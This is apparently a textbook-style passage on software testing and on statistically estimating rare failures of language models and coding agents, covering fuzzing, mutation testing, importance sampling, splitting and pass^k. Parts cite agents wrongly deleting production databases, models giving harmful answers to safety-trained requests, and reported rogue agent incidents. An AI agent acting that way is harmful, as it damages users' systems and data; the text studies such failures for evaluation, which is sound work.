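A fuzzer generates inputs automatically and runs the program on them, often millions of times. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, randomly changes sample files and tries to reach new paths through the program's code. Fuzzers usually look for crashes and memory errors, because these are faults whatever the program is meant to do.

A fuzzer that generated short lists would soon make `spread_rule` crash on an empty one. It would never detect the failure in `spread_loop`, which returns a wrong number without crashing, unless the tester also supplied a property or another way to check the answer.

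A crash can come from a bug in older code rather than from the newest change. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews Opad, a tool that looks for crashes and memory errors in repaired programs. Opad rejected 321 of 427 patches that had passed their tests but that researchers had labelled as wrong. It also flagged a valid patch, because the test triggered an unrelated bug already in the program.

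### Comparing a program with a reference

Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and reports any difference. For the list `[-5, -2]`, the reference program `spread_complete` returns 3 and the program being tested returns 5. Testers don't have to write the expected answers by hand, so they can use as many inputs as time allows.

The comparison must include everything the specification requires. Jain (2025), in *Coding Evals*, describes a task that requires returning the sorted, unique elements common to two lists. A program that returned them unsorted still passed the tests. Jain also describes an automatic translation of Google's Zopfli compression library from C to Rust. The developers checked it on a million inputs by comparing how well the two versions compressed the data, which could miss other differences.

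In 2023, EvalPlus made differential testing prominent in evaluating code models. It took inputs written by a model, varied them to make many more, removed any that the task did not allow, and ran a reference solution to get the expected outputs. The resulting HumanEval+ has 80 times as many tests as HumanEval (de Bekker, 2024, *AI for Software Engineering*). MBPP+ has 35 times as many as MBPP, a set of simple Python problems that originally had three tests each, all shown to the model.

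The larger suites exposed wrong programs that had passed the original tests, but they also inherited some of the benchmark's mistakes. De Bekker found incorrect reference solutions in HumanEval, and the extended versions had used these to produce expected outputs. When the expected output is wrong, a correct program fails and a program that repeats the reference's mistake passes.

### Patches that behave differently from the developers' fix

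In a whole project, it is harder to tell whether a difference from the reference solution is a mistake. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 patches, generated by three systems, that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When the researchers ran all the test files in each project, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

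The researchers then built PatchDiff to compare each patch with the developers' fix:

1. PatchDiff finds functions that lead to the changed code and that the developers' tests call directly.
2. It gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
3. If the new tests fail with both patches, the model tries to repair them.
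4. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch. It keeps a test that passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). The full developer tests had missed 215 of these.

One of the patches was for a bug in SymPy. With automatic evaluation turned off, the library raised an error when creating an ordinary point because it wrongly treated the coordinates as imaginary. The generated patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This fixed the reported crash but also allowed points whose coordinates really were imaginary. PatchDiff generated a test that tried to create such a point, and only the developers' version rejected it.

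The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 wrong, 4 right and 51 uncertain. One uncertain patch stopped the plotting library Matplotlib from crashing when it saved a figure for later use. The reloaded figure could no longer access its canvas, whereas with the developers' version it could. It was unclear from the issue which behaviour the user wanted.

Wang and colleagues estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the systems' resolve rates by a little over 6 percentage points. This estimate counts none of the uncertain patches as wrong. If all of them were wrong, wrong patches would make up 95% of the sample instead of 29%.

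Wu and colleagues therefore treat a difference as a reason to inspect a patch rather than proof of an error. They review an earlier study of Java repairs in which generated tests flagged 16 of 257 patches that researchers had labelled correct. Ten of the 16 labels turned out to be wrong, and the other six flags were false alarms.

### Testing the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests can detect mistakes. The tester makes small changes to a program, each of which produces a mutant, and runs the tests on every mutant. The tests kill a mutant if at least one result differs from the original program's. The measure is

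mutation score = killed mutants / (killed mutants + surviving mutants)

The score leaves out equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original, so no test could kill them. Here are four mutants of `spread_complete`, tested with the three visible tests:

| Mutant | Result |
|---|---|
| `max(xs) + min(xs) if xs else 0` | killed by `[3, 8]` |
| `max(xs) - min(xs) if xs else 1` | survives |
| `max(xs) - min(xs)` | survives |
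| `max(xs) - min(xs) if len(xs) > 1 else 0` | equivalent |

The tests kill one of the three mutants that count, so their score is 1/3. Adding the empty list as a test kills the other two and raises the score to 1. But `spread_loop` also passes all four tests, because none of the mutants contains a mistake like its own. A perfect mutation score shows only that the tests detect the kinds of mistake the tester introduced.

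Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, make the mutants more realistic by having a language model write plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests. They then generate new tests to reject those patches. They applied the new tests to 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents. All of these patches had passed SWE-bench Verified.

| Added tests | Tasks on which a passing patch now fails | Average drop in resolve rate |
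|---|---|---|
| UTBoost, an earlier method | 10 of 500 | 0.70 points |
| SWE-ABS, initial tests | 190 of 500 | 10.34 points |
| With tests for unvisited code | 198 of 500 | 11.30 points |
| With tests from mutants | 251 of 500 | 14.56 points |

The full set of tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's resolve rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped to fifth place. In one Django task, the fix had to pass a database password to another program as text. The original tests used only text passwords, so they accepted 25 patches that didn't convert the password to text. A test with a numeric password rejected them.

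A manual check found 53 tasks where some of the new tests were too strict because they depended on details of the developers' own fix, and the team revised or removed those tests. Leaving out these tasks reduces the rejections to 1,683 and the average drop to 11.2 points. The true number of wrong patches is still uncertain, because Yu and colleagues did not measure how many correct patches the remaining tests reject.

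In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes, which often handled the main case but missed unusual ones. Only 7 had boundary or off-by-one errors.

### Reaching a bug without noticing it

A test can trigger a bug without detecting it. Suppose a model reads `spread_loop` and writes a test for `[-5, -2]`. If it works out the expected answer from the code instead of the task, it will write 5, the same wrong answer the code returns, and the test will pass.

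Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured how often this happens. They generated 233,300 programs with five models and found 73,785 that behaved differently from the reference solutions. They discarded faults that at least a quarter of the available tests would trigger, then kept the hardest remaining fault for each model and task, which left 6,066 faults.

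Models then wrote tests for the faulty programs. The researchers assembled these tests into suites, each built to one of three standard criteria: running every line, taking both branches of every condition, or detecting as many mutants (copies of the program with small deliberate changes) as possible. Each suite had to match the whole collection of tests on its criterion.

| Criterion | Faults triggered |
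|---|---|
| Every line | 32.9% |
| Both sides of every condition | 38.9% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% |

Under all three criteria, the suites detected about 1% to 2% of the faults. The researchers then hid the faulty code and had a model write the expected answers from the task description alone. Detection improved by around 6.6% on average and rose from 1% to 28.6% in the best case.

These figures apply to the hardest faults, and many others are easy to find. About 16% of the faulty programs failed on more than 99% of the tests. Half of the 233,300 programs came from deliberately defective task descriptions, such as ones that left out information, so some of the faults may come from reasonable interpretations of an unclear request.

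Good tests must also accept correct programs. SWEPatchTest, another benchmark that Wu and colleagues review, runs model-written tests on 82,579 patches for 619 tasks. With the best configuration, the tests failed on the original bug and passed on the developers' fix in 59.3% of tasks. They did this and also classified every sampled patch correctly in only 9.2% of tasks. The benchmark's official tests supplied the correct labels, so mistakes in those tests would affect this result.

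### How much a clean run proves

When a program passes every trial, the number of trials limits how often it could still fail. If it fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent random inputs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the true failure rate because, if the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests would be less than 5%.

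To show that a program fails on at most 1 input in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even if they were random, the 30 to 50 inputs per problem that Jain reports for LiveCodeBench would only bound the failure rate at about 6% to 10%. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the developer then fixes the bug, the program has changed and the tester has to start the count again.

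The same arithmetic applies to rare outputs from a model, where each trial is a response instead of a run of one program.

### Why a failure count is not a failure rate

The 3/n bound applies only to inputs generated in the same way as the trial inputs. Suppose a generator makes lists of 20 whole numbers, each chosen at random from −1,000 to 999. Half of the possible numbers are negative, so the chance that all 20 are negative is 0.5²⁰, or about 1 in a million. A run of 30,000 lists has a 3% chance of including an all-negative list, so `spread_loop` would almost certainly pass. The resulting bound of 1 in 10,000 would be correct for this generator.

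A second generator produces boundary cases. It chooses with equal probability between an empty list, a single number, one number repeated, a list of only negative numbers and a list of only positive numbers. The single and repeated numbers are negative half the time, so `spread_loop` fails on half of those lists. It fails on every all-negative list and never on the empty or all-positive ones, which makes its average failure rate 40%. Ten trials therefore have a 99.4% chance of finding the bug.

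Neither 1 in a million nor 40% describes how often a user would get a wrong answer. That depends on the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in use:

failure rate in use = sum over all kinds of input of (share of use × failure rate on that kind)

A shop that applies `spread_loop` to its stock counts will never see a failure, because stock counts are not negative. A weather service might use it to find the daily temperature range in a town where every reading is below zero on 73 days a year. It would get a wrong answer on all of those days, a failure rate of 20%.

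Boundary tests are therefore good for finding bugs but not for estimating how often users will meet them. Similarly, the tests in *SWE-ABS* rejected 19.8% of the patches, but how often a rejected patch fails may vary widely between users. For example, a missing conversion to text affects only users with numeric passwords.

### Estimating what a fuzzer has not found

Böhme cites an argument by Hamlet and Taylor that no amount of fuzzing without a failure can give any degree of confidence that a program has no vulnerabilities. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, estimates something more limited: the chance that the next input will reveal new behaviour. The method comes from ecology, where researchers use a sample of insects to estimate how many species they have yet to see. In fuzzing, each input is an individual and each path through the program is a species. The Good-Turing estimate is

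chance that the next input takes a new path ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of paths that exactly one input has taken, and n is the number of inputs so far. To see why, take one input out of the sample and treat it as the next to arrive. Its path is new only if no other input took it, and this is true of f₁ of the n inputs.

Böhme ran AFL on the image library libjpeg-turbo. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, there were 95 such paths and the estimate was 0.8 in a million. No crash had occurred by either point. Because Böhme counts a new kind of crash as a new species, the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input will cause a new kind of crash.

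A related formula estimates the number of paths still to be found as about f₁² / (2 × f₂), where f₂ is the number of paths that exactly two inputs have taken. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths and f₂ was 70, so the estimate was about 1,430 more paths, or about 6,370 in total. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. The early estimate was therefore probably too high, although it correctly indicated that the search was far from complete.

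AFL chooses inputs based on what it has already found, which violates the formula's assumption that samples are independent. Böhme still found that the estimates became more accurate as the runs grew longer. These estimates are hard to check because nobody can work out exactly how much of a large program is reachable. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a way to test how reliable they are.

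A fuzzer can accurately estimate that it has almost no chance of finding new behaviour and still miss a bug. In `spread_loop`, a list of 20 negative numbers takes the same path as any other list of 20 numbers, so a fuzzer could cover every path without detecting the wrong answers.

The estimate also describes the fuzzer's inputs, which may be very unlike a user's. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to reports from people who test software before its release. Here f₁ is the number of defects that exactly one report mentions, and n is the number of reports. If the testers use the software as later users will, their use reflects the operational profile, so nobody has to estimate it separately.

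They call the result a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true figure 7.7%, but the estimate was too low in 43% of samples. The simulation also assumes that every user meets a defect, whereas in practice the calculation must include people who had no trouble. If 1,000 testers send 50 reports and four defects are reported only once each, 8% of the next reports should concern a new defect, but only about 0.4% of the next users should meet one.

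### When testing would take too long

For the most critical software, the number of trials needed becomes impractical. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that such systems need. Suppose a flight-control program must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the program or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

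Butler and Finelli also reject two shortcuts. The first is to use reliability growth models, which predict future failures from how quickly past failures became rarer, but these require too much testing. The second is to run several separately written versions of a program and count on them not failing together. If two versions each fail on 1 input in 100,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on only 1 in 10 billion. But if both programmers start `high` at 0, the two versions fail on the same lists and the second adds no protection. Showing that failures are independent at such low rates would take an impractical amount of testing.

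Later authors largely accept the argument for extreme requirements but disagree about how much it rules out. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability with scientific support are relatively modest. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore adds that developers who merely follow a standard that does not require measurement may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

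A formal proof can cover every input without any trials, but only for the part of the system it describes. Böhme mentions a 2017 theft of $31 million from the blockchain platform Ethereum. Researchers had proved the underlying protocol sound, but the thief exploited a flaw in the code that implemented it.

Most software has less demanding requirements. A computer can run `spread_loop` 30,000 times in about a second, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 is easy to reach for a function this small. It is much harder to obtain 30,000 inputs that represent what users will give it.

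## Estimating how often a model misbehaves rarely

`spread_loop` fails on the same lists every time, so a tester only has to find those lists. A language model picks its words partly at random, so even a single prompt has a failure rate. A coding agent might handle a request properly almost every time but delete the wrong files once in a million attempts. A developer needs an estimate of that rate to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and one example of the failure doesn't provide it.

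Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to open models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they always chose the most probable next word. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. A test with one answer per request would have missed most of these failures, as well as the difference between the models.

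### Why plain sampling takes so many runs

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to run the model n times and divide the number of failures by n. If the true rate p is small, the typical error as a fraction of p is

relative error ≈ 1 / √(n × p)

If a model fails at rate p, the expected number of failures in n runs is n × p. Estimating p with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. This requires 100 million runs at a failure rate of one in a million, and 100 billion at one in a billion, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note for the latter in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

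Such low rates matter because people use models heavily. Over ten million calls, a failure rate of one in a million produces ten failures on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000, or about 99.995%. Yet a trial of 10,000 calls would have a 99% chance of showing no failures. The 3/n rule would then rule out only rates above 3 in 10,000, a rate that would produce an average of 3,000 failures in ten million calls.

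An overall failure rate of one in a million can also arise because every prompt fails once in a million attempts, or because one prompt in a million fails every time. Some of the methods below estimate the rate for one fixed prompt, and others estimate it across a collection of prompts.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling takes outputs from a second model that fails more often, then corrects for the difference. For k outputs x₁ to xₖ, the formula is

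estimated rate = (1/k) × sum of h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where h(x) is 1 if the output is a failure and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the output's probability under the original model, and q(x) is its probability under the second model.

Suppose a harmful output has a probability of one in a million under the original model and one in ten under the second model. Each time it appears in a sample from the second model, it counts as 0.000001 / 0.1 = 0.00001 of a failure. It should appear about 50 times in 500 samples, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.00001 / 500, or one in a million. The typical error is about 13%. Sampling from the original model would take about 56 million runs to get an error that small.

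Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 plain samples would usually include no failures. In their tests, importance sampling generally matched the estimates from plain sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

They also used it to study how much the wording of a request matters, by having another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. The estimated rate often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it was 5 in a trillion for the original and 1.5 in 1,000 for the most harmful rewording. The lower figure is uncertain because the plain-sampling checks used only 10,000 runs per request, far too few to confirm a rate that low. But the wide variation suggests that a very low rate for one prompt is weak evidence of low rates for similar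 prompts.

Importance sampling can badly underestimate how often a model fails if the second model rarely or never produces one form of the failure. Suppose an agent can wrongly delete a database with a direct command (0.4 in a million runs) or through a script (0.6 in a million). If the second model often uses the command but never the script, the estimate will settle at 0.4 in a million instead of 1 in a million, however many samples the researcher takes, and the researcher won't be able to tell from the samples that a form of the failure is missing.

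The results are more erratic if the second model uses the script occasionally, say once in 100,000 runs. With 500 samples, about 199 in 200 estimates will miss the script and come out near 0.4 in a million. The remaining one will include it once and come out at about 120 in a million. The average over many estimates is correct, but almost every estimate is too low.

Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on much rarer events, training a second model for each one. To check the results, they needed events whose true rates they could calculate, so most of their events were the appearance of a particular word in a short text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, including those it doesn't pick, so even texts without the word help to estimate the word's true rate.

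For words that appear in between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million of GPT-2 Small's 50-token texts, a method that trains a second model needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true rate 95% of the time. Plain sampling needed about 92 million. That is an 84,000-fold saving in samples, but training the second model reduced the saving in computing time to about 950-fold. For more common events, training can take more computing time than it saves. When the event was three common words appearing in a set order, which happened in 2.6 texts per 1,000, the method took about 59 times as much computing time as plain sampling.

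The method also saved less when an event had several parts. When three words had to appear in any order, it reduced samples by at most 196-fold and computing time by at most 11-fold. This matters for agents because many of their serious failures have several parts. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive command.

### Multilevel splitting

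Multilevel splitting treats a rare event as a series of more common steps. It needs a score, s, that rises as the model gets closer to the failure. For a series of rising thresholds L₁ to Lₘ, the last of which marks the failure itself,

P(s ≥ Lₘ) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ Lₘ | s ≥ Lₘ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the failure is a response of more than 32,000 tokens, which wastes time and money. The score is the length of the response, and in this invented example one in ten responses that pass each level also pass the next:

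| Length in tokens | Share of the previous level that passes | Share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| over 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| over 2,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| over 4,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| over 8,000 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| over 16,000 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| over 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.000001 |

To estimate these shares, a researcher runs 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest responses. The researcher then makes small changes to those 100 prompts to produce 1,000 new ones, all with responses longer than the cutoff for the first 100. The researcher keeps the top 100 again and repeats the process until it reaches the failure.

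Six rounds take about 6,000 responses. If the prompts in each round were independent, the typical error would be about 23%, and reducing it to 10% would take about 32,000 responses instead of 100 million. The real error is larger, because prompts that descend from the same survivor resemble one another.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used splitting to estimate how often models produce excessively long responses. The method needs only a model's replies, so they could apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open models. The method could produce an estimate from as few as 200 responses.

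These rates apply only to the artificial prompts in the study. The researchers turned random numbers into strings of tokens by a fixed rule, and the rates changed substantially when they used a different rule. They describe the results as a controlled way to compare models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. OpenAI's deployment simulation tests models on realistic prompts, but Eshra and colleagues note that it becomes less precise when events are very rare.

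Length is easy to measure, but many failures have no obvious equivalent score. An agent has either deleted the database or not, so a score of 0 or 1 has no intermediate levels for splitting to use. *SCARCE* (2026) addresses this problem for conversations in which a small share of users try to make a model break its safety policy, by learning from data which conversations are close to a violation. But Yang and colleagues point out that learning such a score is itself a rare-event problem, since it takes a million ordinary runs on average to see a one-in-a-million failure once.

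A badly designed score can also make the search miss a failure. If an agent can delete a database in a single step from a state that looks harmless, splitting may discard that state early because its score is low.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly changes complete outputs and favours those that score higher. The paper separates estimating how often rare events happen from exploring what they look like, which developers also need to know to prevent them. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, the method worked well for moderately rare events but found none with rates below about 1 in 100,000. They attribute this to its small changes, which make it hard to reach failures that look very different from ordinary outputs.

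### Weighted ensemble sampling

Weighted ensemble sampling takes every word from the original model but gives more attempts to partial outputs that look likely to end in failure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted it from physical simulations. It works as follows:

1. Start N outputs, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the model extend each output by a few tokens.
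3. Group partial outputs that seem to have similar chances of ending in failure.
4. Copy or drop outputs at random so that each group has about the same number, and divide the group's total weight equally among them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the outputs are complete, then add up the weights of those that failed.

Suppose there are eight partial outputs, each with a weight of 1/8, and only one looks suspicious. After step 4, four copies of the suspicious output share its weight, so each has a weight of 1/32. Four of the other seven outputs remain and share a weight of 7/8. If two of the suspicious copies fail and no other output does, the estimated failure rate is 2/32, or about 6%. With plain sampling, the suspicious output would have only one chance to fail, so the estimate would be 0 or 1/8.

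The method is correct on average however the researcher forms the groups, because copying an output divides its weight among the copies. The grouping affects how much the estimates vary, though. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of grouping partial stories when measuring how often a small story-writing model produced toxic text from a particular opening.

| How the partial stories were grouped | Average estimate | Runs with an estimate of zero | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
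|---|---|---|---|
| By the model's internal state, then by toxicity score | 12.9 in a million | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| By toxicity score only | 18.6 in a million | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| At random | 21.4 in a million | 91.2% | 0.18 |

The best grouping only doubled the efficiency of plain sampling, and the other two reduced it. Toxicity alone was a poor guide early on, probably because stories that become toxic often start like any other. Even with the best grouping, the estimates varied between runs by more than their average, so a single estimate could be far off.

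The comparison is also less precise than it appears in the table. Liu and colleagues took the true rate to be 12.4 in a million, based on about a million plain samples. Only about 13 of those samples were toxic stories, so the reference rate has a typical error of about 28%.

The method's samples remain useful if the definition of a failure changes. In another test, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold after collecting their samples, which raised the reference rate from 44 to 289 in a million. The weighted ensemble estimates that used the model's internal state were within about 2% of the new rate. Two methods that had steered the model towards the original, narrower kind of failure gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had rarely produced the milder stories that now counted as failures.

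### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Developers may also want to know how bad the worst prompt will be among far more prompts than they can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the failure rate of each test prompt and study how the highest rates grow with the number of prompts. If Q(n) is the rate that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds, they assume that for large n

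−ln Q(n) = C / n^β

where C and β are positive constants that they fit to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. With this formula, every tenfold increase in n divides −ln Q(n) by the same amount. In this invented example, the test has 1,000 prompts and the last two rows are forecasts:

| Number of prompts, n | −ln Q(n) | Failure rate of the riskiest prompt in n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
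| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | about 1 in 60 |

No prompt in this test failed more than about once in 10,000 attempts, but the forecast is that one prompt in 100,000 will fail about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024 with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest rate for any prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true rate 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

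The forecast depends heavily on ten prompts, so a different random test set can produce a different forecast. Like the 3/n bound, it assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as those in real use.

Measuring each prompt's failure rate also takes a lot of computation. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues used a substitute they could calculate directly, such as the probability of one particular harmful sentence. Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling to estimate how often the model gives any harmful answer. Using 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests, they accurately predicted the highest rates in the other 70%. This was easier than forecasting real use because the second group was only about twice as large as the first and contained rewordings of many of the same requests.

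### Scoring the estimates

To compare these methods, researchers need events with known rates and a way to score each error. Squared error works badly for tiny rates. If the true rate is one in a million, an estimate of zero has a smaller squared error than three in a million, although zero would be far more misleading. Measuring errors in orders of magnitude avoids this, but an estimate of zero then has an infinite error.

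Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite. If r is the true rate and g is the estimate,

loss = ∫ from r to g of (t − r) / (t + ε)^α dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when g is zero, and α controls whether low or high estimates cost more. The score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a method gets the best expected score by reporting its honest best estimate. When Parulekar and Liu average over many events, they multiply each loss by r^(α−2), so that a tenfold error counts about equally for common and rare events. Ignoring ε, the weighted losses are:

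| α | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 6.70 | 1.40 |

The best method depended on α. The researchers compared a form of multilevel splitting with QLD, an older method that tends to overestimate how often rare events happen. With α = 1.5, splitting did better on two of the three models and about as well on the third. With α = 2, QLD did better because its estimates were less often too low. A developer who mainly fears false reassurance might reasonably prefer QLD, while one with few people to investigate false alarms might prefer splitting.

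The three models had only one, two and four layers, and the event was always a particular token becoming the model's most likely next token. The splitting method also searches through the model's internal states, and real text may be unable to produce some of them. The reference rates for the rarest tokens are uncertain too, because they come from about 4.3 billion random inputs. In a sample of that size, an event with a rate of one in a billion would occur only about four times, which gives a typical error of 48%.

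Yang and colleagues repeat each estimate and report the largest error, in orders of magnitude, among the most accurate 95% of the results. They avoid average squared error because a few huge overestimates can dominate it, and a small number of repeats may include none of them. In one of their comparisons, the event with the worst estimates appeared to improve most over plain sampling when measured by squared error, because most of its estimates were far too low and squared error hardly penalises underestimates.

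### What changes with coding agents

Nearly all of these tests used short texts from small or medium-sized open models. No published tests seem to cover coding agents, although Yang and colleagues cite agents that delete production databases as a reason for their work. Most of the methods would be harder to use on agents.

Importance sampling suffers because an agent's run is long. The weight of a run is the product of the probability ratios for all its actions:

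weight = p(action 1)/q(action 1) × p(action 2)/q(action 2) × …

Each probability is conditional on everything that has happened so far. The product omits the results of commands because a computer responds to a command in the same way whichever model issued it. If each ratio is typically 10% above or below 1, independently of the others, the product over 200 actions will typically be too high or too low by a factor of about four. A few runs can then dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues give a similar formula for conversations with several turns but have not tested it.

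Splitting and weighted ensembles require restarting a run from the middle, often many times. With text, this means copying the words so far, but with an agent it also means copying the files, databases and running programs. A researcher can do this inside a sealed test environment, but can't restore the earlier state once an email has gone out or an outside service has recorded a payment.

An agent's actions can, however, provide natural levels for splitting. Suppose an agent connects to the live database in 1 run in 100, changes it in 1 in 100 of those runs, and deletes a table in 1 in 100 of the runs that change it. A researcher could estimate the rate of each step separately and multiply them to get the overall rate of one in a million. But these levels would miss runs in which the agent deletes a table indirectly, for example by running an old clean-up script without connecting to the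 database itself.

Cost also matters more. If each run costs $1, the 100 million runs for plain sampling would cost $100 million, while splitting would cost about $32,000 under ideal conditions. Checking the runs may cost more than producing them if a person has to read each one.

An automatic judge is cheaper, but its false alarms can far outnumber the real failures when failures are rare. If a model fails once in a million runs and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless runs, a million runs will produce about 1,000 false alarms and one real failure. None of these estimators removes this error, because they all estimate how often the judge flags a run. When a failure can be detected from the final state, it is therefore safer to check that state directly, for example by testing whether a table still exists.

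Developers also have to state whether a rate is per call or per run. If an agent makes 200 calls in a run and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, about 1 run in 5,000 will fail.

### Why incident counts do not give a rate

Fortune reported in October 2026 (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The cases show that such failures happen, but calculating their rate requires knowing how many runs they came from. Nineteen failures would be a rate of about 2 in a million if there were ten million runs, or about 2 in a billion if there were ten billion.

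Knowing the number of runs would not be enough to estimate the rate if the list is incomplete. If OpenAI detected and published only one failure in ten, the true rate would be ten times the estimate. The runs would also have to be comparable, because an agent with access to live systems can cause failures that an agent in a sealed test environment cannot. If the list were complete and the runs comparable, 19 cases would give the rate with a typical error of about 23%.

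## Whether success repeats from run to run

A serious failure may happen once in a million runs, but ordinary failures are common, and an agent often fails at a task it solved on its previous run. *Pass^k*, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, measures how reliably success repeats. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that deal with customers, introduced this measure for work in which every attempt needs to succeed.

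### The chance that every attempt succeeds

To estimate pass^k, an evaluator runs the agent n times on a task, counts the c successes, and computes

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass^k is the fraction of possible picks of k runs that contain only successes. Suppose an agent repairs `spread_rule` in 7 of 10 runs. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three runs, and C(7, 3) = 35 of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 0.292. Only one of the same 120 picks contains only failures, so pass@3, the chance of at least one success, is 1 − 1/120, or 0.992.

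A simpler estimate raises the observed success rate to the power k, which here gives 0.7³ = 0.343. This estimate is too high on average, for the same reason that the corresponding estimate of pass@k is too low. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which runs each of 507 business tasks 20 times, gives both formulas. Their results get closer as the number of runs grows.

*Bank-World* (2026) points out that pass^k predicts the result of k new attempts only if the attempts are independent and the agent's setup stays the same. Jarmak notes that shared caches and outages at the model's provider can link the results of several runs.

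Two agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^k:

| Agent | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 70% of tasks | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Solves every task 70% of the time | 70% | 97.3% | 34.3% |

A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent. The second agent could fail at any task, but a user who notices the failure can usually fix it by trying again.

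### Steady averages and unsteady tasks

Real agents fall between these extremes. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open models in two harnesses at two randomness settings, and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks.

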